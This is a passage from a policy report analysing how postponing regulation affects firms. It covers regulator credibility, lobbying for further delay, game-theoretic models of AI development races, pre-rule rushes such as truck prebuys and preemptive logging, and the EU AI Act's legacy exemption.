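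The advantage also disappears if rivals can copy the innovation. When 80 percent of each firm's technology leaks to the other, neither does any research, and society gets about 91 percent of the possible gain. Rivals might copy the safety tests that AI developers publish just as easily. Puller did not try to generalise his results, which he said were sensitive to the equations and numbers he had chosen. The firms in his model also know exactly how the regulator will behave and deal with it only once, so the regulator has no reputation to lose.

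### What firms learn from a postponement

Real firms have to guess how determined a regulator is, and they can learn from what it does. Suppose a tough regulator will eventually apply the rule but postpones 20 percent of the time at each deadline. A soft regulator will never apply the rule. It postpones 90 percent of the time and otherwise lets the deadline pass without enforcing the rule. Firms initially think there is an 80 percent chance that their regulator is tough.

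If 100 regulators were in this position, 80 would be tough and 20 soft. At the deadline, 16 of the tough ones and 18 of the soft ones would postpone. Only 16 of those 34 are tough, so firms that see a postponement should lower their estimate of the chance that their regulator is tough from 80 to 47 percent. After a second postponement, about 3 tough regulators and 16 soft ones would remain, and the estimate would fall to about 16 percent.

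In the earlier preparation example, the firm stopped preparing for a rule 28 months away once its belief fell below about 50 percent. Here, one postponement lowers that belief to 47 percent, so the firm would stop preparing. The 47 percent is also the chance that the rule ever applies. The chance that it applies on the new date is only 38 percent, because even a tough regulator may postpone again.

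Now suppose the technical standards were visibly unready, so that a tough regulator would have postponed 80 percent of the time. Then 64 tough regulators postpone along with 18 soft ones. Belief that the regulator is tough falls only to 78 percent, so the firm keeps preparing.

| How often a tough regulator would have postponed | Belief after one postponement | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 16% |
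| 50% | 69% | 55% |
| 80% | 78% | 76% |

How much a delay changes firms' belief depends on how differently the two kinds of regulator would have behaved, so firms learn very little from a delay that almost any government would have allowed. But a soft government can create its own excuse for delay, for instance by understaffing the committees that write the standards. If firms suspect this, they should treat the unready standards as a sign of softness, and their belief should fall below 78 percent.

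A regulator with a good reputation can postpone a deadline once and keep most of its credibility. If firms had started out 95 percent sure that the regulator was tough, one unexplained postponement would have lowered their confidence to 81 percent, and a second would have lowered it to 48 percent.

In Kleit's model, granting relief shows the firm that the head of government can overrule the agency, so the firm does no early work for the next deadline. A government that understands this may enforce a rule even when relief would cost less at the time. A patient government cares about losing that early work, but one facing an election may not. In one of Kleit's numerical examples, the government is as patient as the firm and late work costs no more than early work. The firm then meets the first standard only if it thinks there is less than a 55 percent chance that the head of government can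 grant relief. If the government is very impatient, that threshold falls to 20 percent.

Making late work more expensive doesn't help much either. The firm then has more to fear from enforcement, but enforcement also becomes more painful for the government, and in most of the examples the second effect is larger. Kleit concluded that a government may need to be less "reasonable" if it wants firms to believe it.

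Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné described a threat of regulation that can stay believable despite repeated delay. In their model, the government decides in each period whether to impose a standard on a firm that is still developing cleaner technology. It imposes the standard with a probability just high enough to keep the firm working at least some of the time. Until the firm makes progress, that probability stays the same, so the firm has no reason to think a rule is less likely after a period without one. The threat works because the government, unlike the regulator of the ten firms, would rather regulate an unprepared firm than have no rule.

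Even there, the firm works less if the government cares more about having a successful domestic technology. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné write that governments that show this concern too openly "are taken hostage". A government that justifies delay by the need to win an AI race shows developers how reluctant it would be to enforce a rule against them.

### Lobbying for the next delay

Winning one delay gives firms more reason to lobby for another. Suppose the regulators in the example postpone only when firms campaign for it. Before the first deadline, a campaign has a 34 percent chance of success. After one postponement, firms think the regulator is more likely to be soft, and the chance rises to 57 percent. After two, it is 78 percent. If a delay is worth 10 to a firm, its expected gain from the campaign rises from 3.4 to 5.7 and then to 7.8. A firm whose share of the campaign's cost is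 5 would stay out the first time but join the second.

The cost of campaigning for another delay may well fall too, since the firms already have their coalition and their contacts with officials. If firms stopped preparing after the first delay, they have more to lose from enforcement and can truthfully tell the regulator that the industry isn't ready. But once firms are sure that the regulator will postpone anyway, a campaign adds nothing, so each firm can save its money.

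Lobbying is also less attractive when delay is hard to grant. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) report in *Innovation and Technology Policy* an argument by David Gerard and Lester Lave that American carmakers found emission deadlines harder to fight than safety deadlines, because delaying the emission rules took an Act of Congress, while the road safety agency could delay its own. Lee and colleagues thought this comparison neglected how much the technologies differed.

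Kleit (1992), in *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulation*, likewise proposed using administrative procedures to commit the government. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, borrowed a solution from monetary policy for a slightly different problem. A government can set a high carbon tax, wait for firms to invest in cleaner technology and then cut the tax to please voters. Firms that expect this do not invest. The government breaks this promise after firms have prepared, but it usually postpones a deadline because they haven't.

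Firms that have already paid to comply may switch to defending the original date, since extra time mostly helps their competitors. Puller gives several examples of firms that invested and then wanted strict rules. Whirlpool designed more efficient refrigerators and lobbied for tougher energy standards. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and supported international limits on them. It also announced it would begin its own phase-out a year early, which some analysts saw as an attempt to hurt competitors that had no alternatives ready.

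Firms that prepared for the original deadline have already spent the money and may defend the new date just as hard. But other firms have seen them lose by preparing, so fewer are likely to join them. They may also fail to persuade a regulator who worries that a strict rule would harm competition. In 1998 the US Department of Energy feared antitrust problems if it required all refrigerators to match those of the most efficient firm.

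A regulator also has to be careful about taking a prepared firm's advice. In 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, and the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with Unocal's research. Unocal had not mentioned that it was seeking patents on the fuel. Courts later allowed it to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed its patent.

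## Does a later rule make AI developers race harder?

A firm preparing for a rule mostly has to guess what the government will do, but a developer in a race also has to guess what its rivals will do and can lose the market by being careful.

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. At equal speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins 75 percent of the time. A developer that goes fast loses an average of 15 to accidents, not counting harm to others. The table shows a developer's expected payoff.

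| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer goes slowly | 50 | 25 |
| Developer goes fast | 60 | 35 |

Going fast adds 10 whatever the rival does, so both go fast and get 35 each. Both would have got 50 by going slowly.

Now suppose a rule would fine a developer 40 for going fast, and let q be the probability that the rule takes effect in time to apply. Going fast is worthwhile only if the expected fine, 40q, is below 10, so the race stops once q is above 25 percent. If q is 50 percent under the original date, neither developer goes fast. A postponement that cuts q to 10 percent restarts the race and leaves both developers worse off, with each one's expected payoff falling from 50 to 31.

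If the prize is 400, going fast adds 100 in expected winnings and costs 15 in accidents. Even if the fine of 40 were certain, it would be smaller than the net gain of 85, so developers race whatever q is, and the rule's date doesn't matter. If the prize is below 60, the extra winnings don't cover the accidents, so nobody races even without a fine. Postponing the rule, which lowers q from 50 to 10 percent, changes what developers do only if the prize is between 76 and 140.

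So if the prize in AI is enormous, the size of a modest fine matters more than its date. With a prize of 400, a fine of 40 percent of the prize would be 160. That fine would stop the race if q were above 53 percent, so its date would matter again.

The two developers may also disagree about q. If one puts it at 50 percent and the other at 10 percent, the first goes slowly and the second goes fast. If the rule doesn't arrive in time, the slow developer gets 25 and the fast one gets 60. If it does, the fast developer pays the fine and is left with 20.

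### Races that end before the rule arrives

In the earlier preparation example, a 16-month delay mattered much less than a loss of belief. In a race, however, the delay can matter a lot, because a rule that starts after the race ends may not restrain anyone.

Suppose everyone is certain that the rule will apply in 12 months, but nobody knows when a developer will win the race. The race has the same chance of ending in each month that it continues, and it lasts 18 months on average. The chance that it is still going when the rule starts is then about 50 percent. If the government postpones the rule by 16 months, that chance falls to about 20 percent, below the 25 percent needed to keep the developers from racing. They start racing even though they fully trust the new date.

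If the race lasts five years on average, the same postponement lowers the chance only from about 80 to about 60 percent, and both developers still go slowly. The effect of a delay therefore depends on how long the race will last, which nobody knows for AI.

This calculation assumes that the fine applies only to a race still under way when the rule starts. If the rule could also penalise earlier conduct, as the tax on past pollution did in Segerson and Wu's river model, developers would gain less from a later start date. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that developers might speed up to finish before the rule applies.

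### When the prize outweighs the penalty

Most later models of AI races cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, and failure means disaster. Teams may dislike losing more than ordinary competitors do, which the model represents as enmity. At the highest level of enmity, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

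Suppose two teams have that much enmity, and dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. That chance rises to 80 percent with five teams and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. It is also zero for the original two teams if differences in capability matter twice as much, because skimping on safety then gives a team too little advantage.

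Nobody in this model can require a minimum level of safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds a weak regulator to a race in which developers either follow or skip safety precautions each round. Those that skip them move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. They may also get caught, in which case they earn nothing for that round. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

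Suppose the race is short and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If everyone skips them, everyone reaches the prize sooner, but a setback probability above 33 percent outweighs that advantage, so developers would collectively be better off safe. However, safe behaviour spreads only if the probability is above 78 percent, because an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it.

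Han and colleagues conclude that regulation of a short race helps only between those two thresholds. Above 78 percent, developers are careful without it, and below 33 percent, it would slow a race that benefits them. By the same reasoning, postponing a rule would do harm only in the middle range. But welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff. If accidents also harm customers and bystanders, a rule could be worthwhile well below 33 percent.

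Neither threshold depends on the chance of getting caught. In the paper's main example of a short race, the prize is worth 100 per round and the ordinary benefit only 4, so losing a round's earnings hardly matters, much as a fine of 40 hardly matters against a prize of 400. In a very long race, ordinary earnings matter more than the distant prize, and a high enough chance of detection makes unsafe behaviour rare. A modest penalty, and therefore the date it takes effect, may matter more to developers who expect a long race, if the rule arrives before the race ends.

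In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their model, when the market is larger than a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### Releasing early, or waiting for a rival to try first

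Competition doesn't always make firms rush. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product now or test it privately first. A firm that releases early learns whether its product is safe and keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

In an invented example of the model, a safe product earns a firm 100 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 450 in liability. Each product has an independent 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and a period of testing would show whether it is. A firm that releases early and alone therefore loses 10 on average in the first period, because its expected earnings are 80 and its expected liability is 90.

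If both products are safe, however, the early firm keeps 70 percent of the second-period market instead of half. That is worth an extra 20 and has a 64 percent chance of happening, so the expected gain is 12.8 and the firm releases early. Its rival reasons the same way, and together they lose 10 that they could have saved by testing.

If the early firm would keep only 60 percent of the market, its expected gain is 6.4, too little to make a firm go first. But if its rival releases early, a firm that does the same splits the first period's expected loss with it and takes on only 5. Each firm will then wait if it expects the other to wait, and release early if it expects the other to release early. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". A believable rule could matter a lot, because it would only have to convince each firm that the other will wait.

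The two firms may instead wait too long if private testing is unreliable and their products are so similar that one firm's release reveals whether the other's is safe. Each firm would then prefer its rival to release first, so both may hold back even when releasing early would raise their combined profit. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the outcome in the model changes from premature release to too much waiting, and finally to a range where neither firm releases early, which is the right choice. A later rule could speed up releases only if the firms already wanted to release early.

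The kind of rule matters too. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) finds that "mandatory release delays" lower the quality of AI products. These delays are waiting periods that a rule imposes between the day a firm announces a finished model and the day it may release it. The rule itself is not postponed, so the finding is not an argument against postponing regulation.

Suppose two firms would release their AI models in month 12. Under a rule requiring a three-month waiting period, they announce in month 9 to keep their place in the market, and stop development then. Customers still get a model in month 12, but it has had three months less development. Under these assumptions, postponing the rule would improve the product. A minimum quality standard has the opposite effect because it keeps a firm working until its model is good enough. Postponing that standard would let firms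 go back to releasing models too early.

Both results depend on details. The waiting period does damage only because firms can't improve a model during it. Qi also calls the paper preliminary. The paper shows that two firms can't both plan to release at the same early moment, since each would gain by releasing slightly sooner, but then describes an equilibrium in which they do.

### Holding back without a rule

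A late rule would do less harm if developers could restrain each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when this is possible. In their model, two firms can race, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

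Suppose that racing side by side would raise each firm's profits by 10 percent a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Slowing to the pace of safety research would then lower their profit growth by 5 percentage points. If racing carries a constant hazard of more than 5 percent a year, both firms are better off slowing down together.

That doesn't guarantee that the firms will hold back. They always race when the risk is low, and restraint is the only stable pattern when it is high. At intermediate levels, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A common rule might then move the firms from racing to restraint, and postponing it would leave them racing.

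Restraint also depends on how well firms can see each other's capabilities, and a developer may have a much stronger model in its laboratory than the one it sells. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden for some time after development, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. It finds that if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain.

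Trust also matters in that model. If a firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be one that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger. In their example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when the teams learn their own capabilities. But these teams choose a safety level once and can't react to one another. Real developers keep making decisions for years, so they can use information to respond when a rival speeds up. A rule that only required developers to disclose their internal models might therefore slow a race, and postponing it could intensify one.

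### How people behaved in a race

All these results assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 338 people recruited online played a two-company race for money. Each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player forward one step, while the unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more for that round. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100.

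A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Before running the experiment, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. They separately measured players' general willingness to take risks, which did not predict unsafe choices either. They added the group with a maximum of 10 percent later.

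The opponent's last move did predict unsafe play. When a player had just chosen safe and the race was level, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe next. A player's position in the race was a less consistent predictor. If both players had just chosen safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, each step ahead slightly raised the estimated odds. The paper's title makes the effect of falling behind sound more certain than these results show.

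Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and earlier moves can affect later ones in ways the statistics don't isolate. Still, the failed prediction counts against the simple theory of penalties. An accident reduces a player's earnings just as a fine would, yet raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference. If companies behaved like these players, a change in the expected penalty might affect them less than seeing a rival cut corners. But companies, unlike the players, have lawyers and finance departments to work out expected penalties.

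*Humans Are More Diverse: Frontier LLMs Show Extreme Policies in Idealised AI Development Races* (2026) has AI models play the same game and extends it to more than two companies. The models' policies were extreme and less varied than people's, so simulated players may be a poor substitute for people in testing how firms would react to a rule.

### One firm's restraint and a common rule

A developer that worries about a race could slow down alone before a rule arrives. In the two-developer example, it would end up with 10 less, and its rival would get 60 instead of 35. Gan estimates how much slowing down alone would improve safety, using a model of three labs in which progress that takes 18 months in a race takes 69 months under a common rule. The racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The table shows what happens when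 one lab or all three cut that share.

| Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one lab cuts to this share | Chance if all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

When one of three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. This achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. A voluntary agreement among the three labs wouldn't last, because each could gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

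The 69-month rule would nearly halt capability research and is far stricter than the postponed rules this report has described. If the common rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the labs would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

The danger comes partly from competition for the prize and partly from each lab's neglect of the harm it does to the others, and the share attributed to competition depends on which is removed first. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the 6 percent under a common rule. If each lab first had to count the full danger its own research creates for all three, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and removing the competition afterwards would account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two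 shares is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

These figures depend on the inputs. Besides the racing speed and the risk, Gan assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that labs spend 5 percent of it on safety, that the prize makes up half the industry's value, and that the discount rate is 3 percent a year. From these inputs, he inferred a strength of competition at which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

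For some inputs, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed racing speed. This happens, for example, when the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed, when a year's pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49 percent, or when more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having powerful models around rather than from building stronger ones. Labs may still race in such cases. When Gan kept the strength of competition fixed and shortened the period, they still raced, but no longer at the speed he had assumed.

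In this model, the labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But real labs publish late and keep much of their work secret, and anything they do publish also reaches foreign competitors.

### From racing to postponed rules

The models differ in whether anyone can restrain the developers, and none of them moves the date on which a rule starts.

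| Model | What the firms choose | What restrains them from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up | Nothing |
| Han and colleagues | Safe or unsafe development | A fixed chance of detection from the first round |
| Choi and colleagues | Early or late release | Liability for harm from the first period |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | How fast to develop | Nothing |
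| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | Nothing |
| Qi | When to release | A quality standard, a waiting period or a tax, each in force from the start |
| Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | How much computing power to spend on research | In one scenario, a common rule in force from the start |

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) doesn't examine the effect of postponing regulation, because the regulator in its model starts immediately. That regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and also promises that no new capability will arrive more than a year late. The deadline in the title is therefore a limit on how far regulation may slow a lab down. In the main scenario, even a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17 months to make the final model safe enough, and the regulator allows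 30 months for the whole period. A late start would use up part of that time.

These models support the claim that postponement makes developers race harder only if the rule restrains something the developers are racing to do and the new date makes the rule noticeably less likely to bind before the race is decided. A limit on the speed of frontier research that applied to all developers would meet the first condition. The EU's high-risk rules mostly don't, because they don't limit the pace of research. The models of early release fit those rules better than the models of a race to superhuman AI.

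Even for a limit on research, the harm from a postponement need not grow in proportion to its length. Gan assumed that three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, when the models are strongest and improve fastest. On that assumption, postponing a common rule from month 12 to month 15 would expose the world to less than a quarter of the total danger, while postponing it from month 15 to month 18 would expose the world to another three quarters.

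## Do firms rush products out before a rule applies?

A firm that knows a rule is coming can prepare for it or try to release its product first. Both are anticipation effects, meaning changes in behaviour between the announcement of a rule and the date it applies. The effect was helpful when the metal finishers cut their emissions while the EPA was considering a stricter rule. Firms have the most reason to rush when the rule contains a legacy exemption for products already on the market.

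Suppose a rule starts in December 2027, and a firm plans to release a hiring tool in February 2028 and sell it for five years. Complying would cost 10 at the start and 2 a year, or 20 in all. The firm could release the tool in November 2027 by skipping some tests, which would cost it 6 in faults and lost customers. If a legacy exemption covers products released before the rule starts, the firm would save 20 and lose 6 by releasing early, so it would hurry. Without the exemption, hurrying would save nothing on compliance, because the tool would have to comply from December anyway.

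A firm rushes a product out only if it believes the rule will start on time. If it sees a 25 percent chance of that, and otherwise expects a postponement of several months, its expected saving from rushing is 5, so it keeps to its original plan. A credible start date therefore has a drawback when a rule exempts products already on the market, because it gives firms more reason to release before that date.

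Now suppose the rule had been due in August 2026 before the government postponed it. The firm could not have finished its tool 18 months early, so it would have complied. With the later date, it can release the tool early enough to be exempt. A tool planned for early 2027 is now exempt without being rushed, and a firm that was rushing to release before August 2026 can slow down. Postponement moves the rush to a later date, without necessarily making it bigger, and exempts everything released between the two dates.

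### Trucks bought before an emission standard

Some of the best measurements of such a rush come from heavy trucks in the United States. Emission standards there apply to new engines, so a haulage company that buys just before a standard takes effect gets a cheaper truck and can run it for years.

The EPA brought a diesel standard forward from 2004 to 2002. *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation* (Lam and Bausell, 2007) uses American and Canadian data from 1992 to 2003 to estimate how many trucks factories would normally have built, given economic growth, fuel and truck prices, the season and the long-run trend. In the six months before the standard applied, production was 20 to 23 percent higher than that estimate. The study doesn't cover what happened afterwards, so it can't show whether companies bought extra trucks or bought the same trucks sooner.

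*Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) examines the periods before and after a 2007 standard cut the permitted soot from new truck engines by 90 percent. The EPA expected the standard to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Industry analysts and manufacturers expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins predicted monthly sales from 1991 to 2015 using economic output, the oil price, the year and the month. In the seven months before the standard, companies bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted, in a market that averaged 14,367. In the seven months after it, they bought about 5,200 fewer. The difference between the two figures is not statistically significant, so companies seem to have mostly bought the same trucks sooner.

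In the journal version of the paper, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) put the total at 31,164 trucks and the environmental damage at up to $118 million over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 per truck. In their model, the extra trucks push down freight rates, so owners scrap their oldest and dirtiest trucks early, which offsets part of the damage.

The size of the rush is much less certain than whether it happened. When Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins counted five months on each side of the date instead of seven, the monthly increase fell to 2,248. When they counted six, it rose to 7,376. Oil prices were moving sharply at the time, which makes it hard to separate their effect from the standard's.

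The timing is also in doubt. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins date the standard to July 2007, but the dealers' association NADA cites a survey that found 104,077 extra purchases in 2005 and 2006, followed by 149,272 fewer in 2007 and 2008. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins use a statistical model that gives each year its own average, so it would miss much of a rush spread over two years. But they criticise several industry estimates for ignoring economic growth and oil prices, and dealers have an interest in showing that emission rules disrupt sales.

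There is less evidence on the 2010 standard. NADA describes the rush before it as "less pronounced", and 2009 was a recession year. The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found no sign that early buying had affected manufacturing jobs around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 or 2014. Kenny Vieth of the forecasting firm ACT Research dismissed the idea that there had been no rush as nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022). Both could be right, since a factory can meet a few months of extra demand with overtime, without hiring.

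### Trees cut before the woodpeckers came

Unlike truck buyers, who knew the date of the standard, landowners in North Carolina faced a rule that might never apply to them. Under the Endangered Species Act, owners may not damage the habitat of a protected species living on their land, but they may cut down every tree if no such animals live there. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines and may travel up to 15 miles to find them. Hosting one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber.

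In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) followed 1,199 forest plots between surveys in 1984 and 1990. They measured the threat of regulation by the number of nearby woodpecker colonies, and controlled for timber value, tree age and type, and site quality. The chance that the owner of a 50-year-old stand would cut it was 44.1 percent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 percent with 171.

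Owners in the areas with the most woodpeckers also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years earlier than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think this difference is more likely to come from a minority who cut much earlier than from everyone cutting slightly earlier. If a tenth of the owners cut when the trees were 40 years old instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. The early cutting removed an estimated 5,090 to 15,144 acres of mature pine, enough in ideal conditions for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies.

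The estimated effect of the number of colonies within 5 miles was in the same direction but not statistically significant. In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber, and more likely to clear the whole stand when they did.

The early cutting doesn't seem to have lasted. Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, found little evidence of it in the 1990s. By then the government had eased the threat of restrictions. A draft manual in 1992 halved the amount of old forest an owner had to keep for each colony, and from 1995 owners who protected their existing woodpeckers could get a promise of no further restrictions. The timing is consistent with these changes having stopped the early cutting, but it doesn't prove that they did.

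A much faster rush followed when North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much as they normally did in a year. Lueck and Michael take the figure from a single newspaper report, headlined "Landowners Saw Opportunity in Government's Delay". A gap before a rule should do the most damage in cases like this, where owners can act quickly and cheaply and the result is irreversible.

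### Which AI systems the EU exempts

A haulage company can exempt only the trucks it buys before a rule applies, which limits how far it can rush. The EU's exemption for high-risk AI systems, in Article 111 of the AI Act, is more generous. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, also rewrote that article.

The exemption covers a whole "type and model" until its design changes significantly. If a firm lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The Act's bans, such as the one on apps that create fake nude images of real people, still apply to exempt systems.

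The table shows how this compares with the Act's other provisions for existing products.

| Kind of AI | Date by which it must be on the EU market | What the provider gains |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk system | Before 2 December 2027 | Exemption until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product | Before 2 August 2028 | Exemption until the design changes significantly |
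| High-risk system for public authorities | Before whichever of those dates applies | The same exemption, but only until 2 August 2030 |
| General-purpose AI model | Before 2 August 2025 | Extra time until 2 August 2027 |
| Generative system whose output needs marking | Before 2 August 2026 | Extra time until 2 December 2026 |

For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, legislators postponed the duties by 12 months but gave manufacturers 24 more months to qualify for the exemption. The original version, the European Union's *Article 111* (2024), set a single cut-off of 2 August 2026 for the exemption, although the duties for these products started a year later. A device that reached the market between those dates would have had to comply from August 2027. The new text sets the cut-off at the date the duties start.

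The original text also set the 2030 date for public authorities, although the law firm Cooley lists it as an extension from 2026. Because that date did not change when the others moved, the longest possible exemption for a public authority's stand-alone system fell from four years to two years and eight months. This matters because many of the most sensitive uses on the high-risk list, such as policing, border control and the courts, are mainly state functions.

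### What counts as a significant change

A private company's exemption has no end date, so its value depends on how long the company can avoid a significant change. The Act's preamble equates such a change with a "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Recital 177* page. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system, software architecture or purpose as examples of changes that may qualify.

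Ordinary updates are harder to classify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if it only does one of the following:

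- extends the tool from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises
- retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications
- changes the scoring weights or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist
- accepts an upgrade in which the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model

In such cases, Schnurr asks whether the provider foresaw the change in the system's first conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. But a legacy system may never have had this assessment. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems lack this baseline, and the same problem should arise for exempt hiring tools. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

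Whether rushing is worthwhile could depend on those guidelines. In the hiring-tool example, the firm saves 2 for every year it goes without making a significant change, and still has to pay the initial 10 when it makes one. If it has to replace the underlying model after a year, it has spent 6 on hurrying to save 2. It would have to go more than three years without a significant change to save more than it spent. If replacing the model doesn't count as a significant change under the guidelines, the firm can keep the tool up to date and save the full 20.

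A broad definition of significant change therefore discourages rushing, but it also gives a firm with an exempt product a reason not to improve it. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins describe the same problem, which economists call the Gruenspecht effect, with vehicles. When a standard makes new vehicles more expensive, owners keep their old ones longer. A hiring firm might likewise keep an exempt tool with a known bias because repairing it properly would make it subject to the whole Act.

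### Will firms rush to beat December 2027?

While the EU was still negotiating the postponement, critics warned that firms would rush products out. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called Article 111 a "loophole" and said he expected firms to hurry out "the more risky ones, because those are the ones that have most obligations". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system released before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that a large part of the high-risk systems released by then would never have to comply.

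Caroli's statement is a fair reading of the law, since she added that a substantial alteration would end the exemption. Vranken's prediction also depends on most firms leaving their designs unchanged for as long as they sell them, which seems unlikely for software built on models that improve every few months. Lagodinsky is right that firms gain more from escaping a rule when complying with it costs more. But the riskiest products may also cost their makers the most when they fail, and he doesn't account for that.

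In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, noted that a later cut-off would let more high-risk systems qualify as "legacy" systems. This would be true even if no firm changed its plans.

Customers may limit the rush. A bank that screens its suppliers for risk might refuse a credit-scoring tool the vendor has never tested against the Act. But Article 111 exempts "operators", which includes companies that use a system as well as those that sell it. An employer that buys an exempt hiring tool therefore avoids the duties the Act would have placed on the employer, and some buyers may prefer exempt products for that reason.

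Liability also gives firms a reason to be careful. An exempt tool must still comply with data protection and discrimination law, and a vendor that skipped its tests would have little evidence to defend itself in court. The risk of liability is lower than it might have been because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive. People still disagree about how much customers or courts will slow firms down.

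### The cut-offs for general-purpose models

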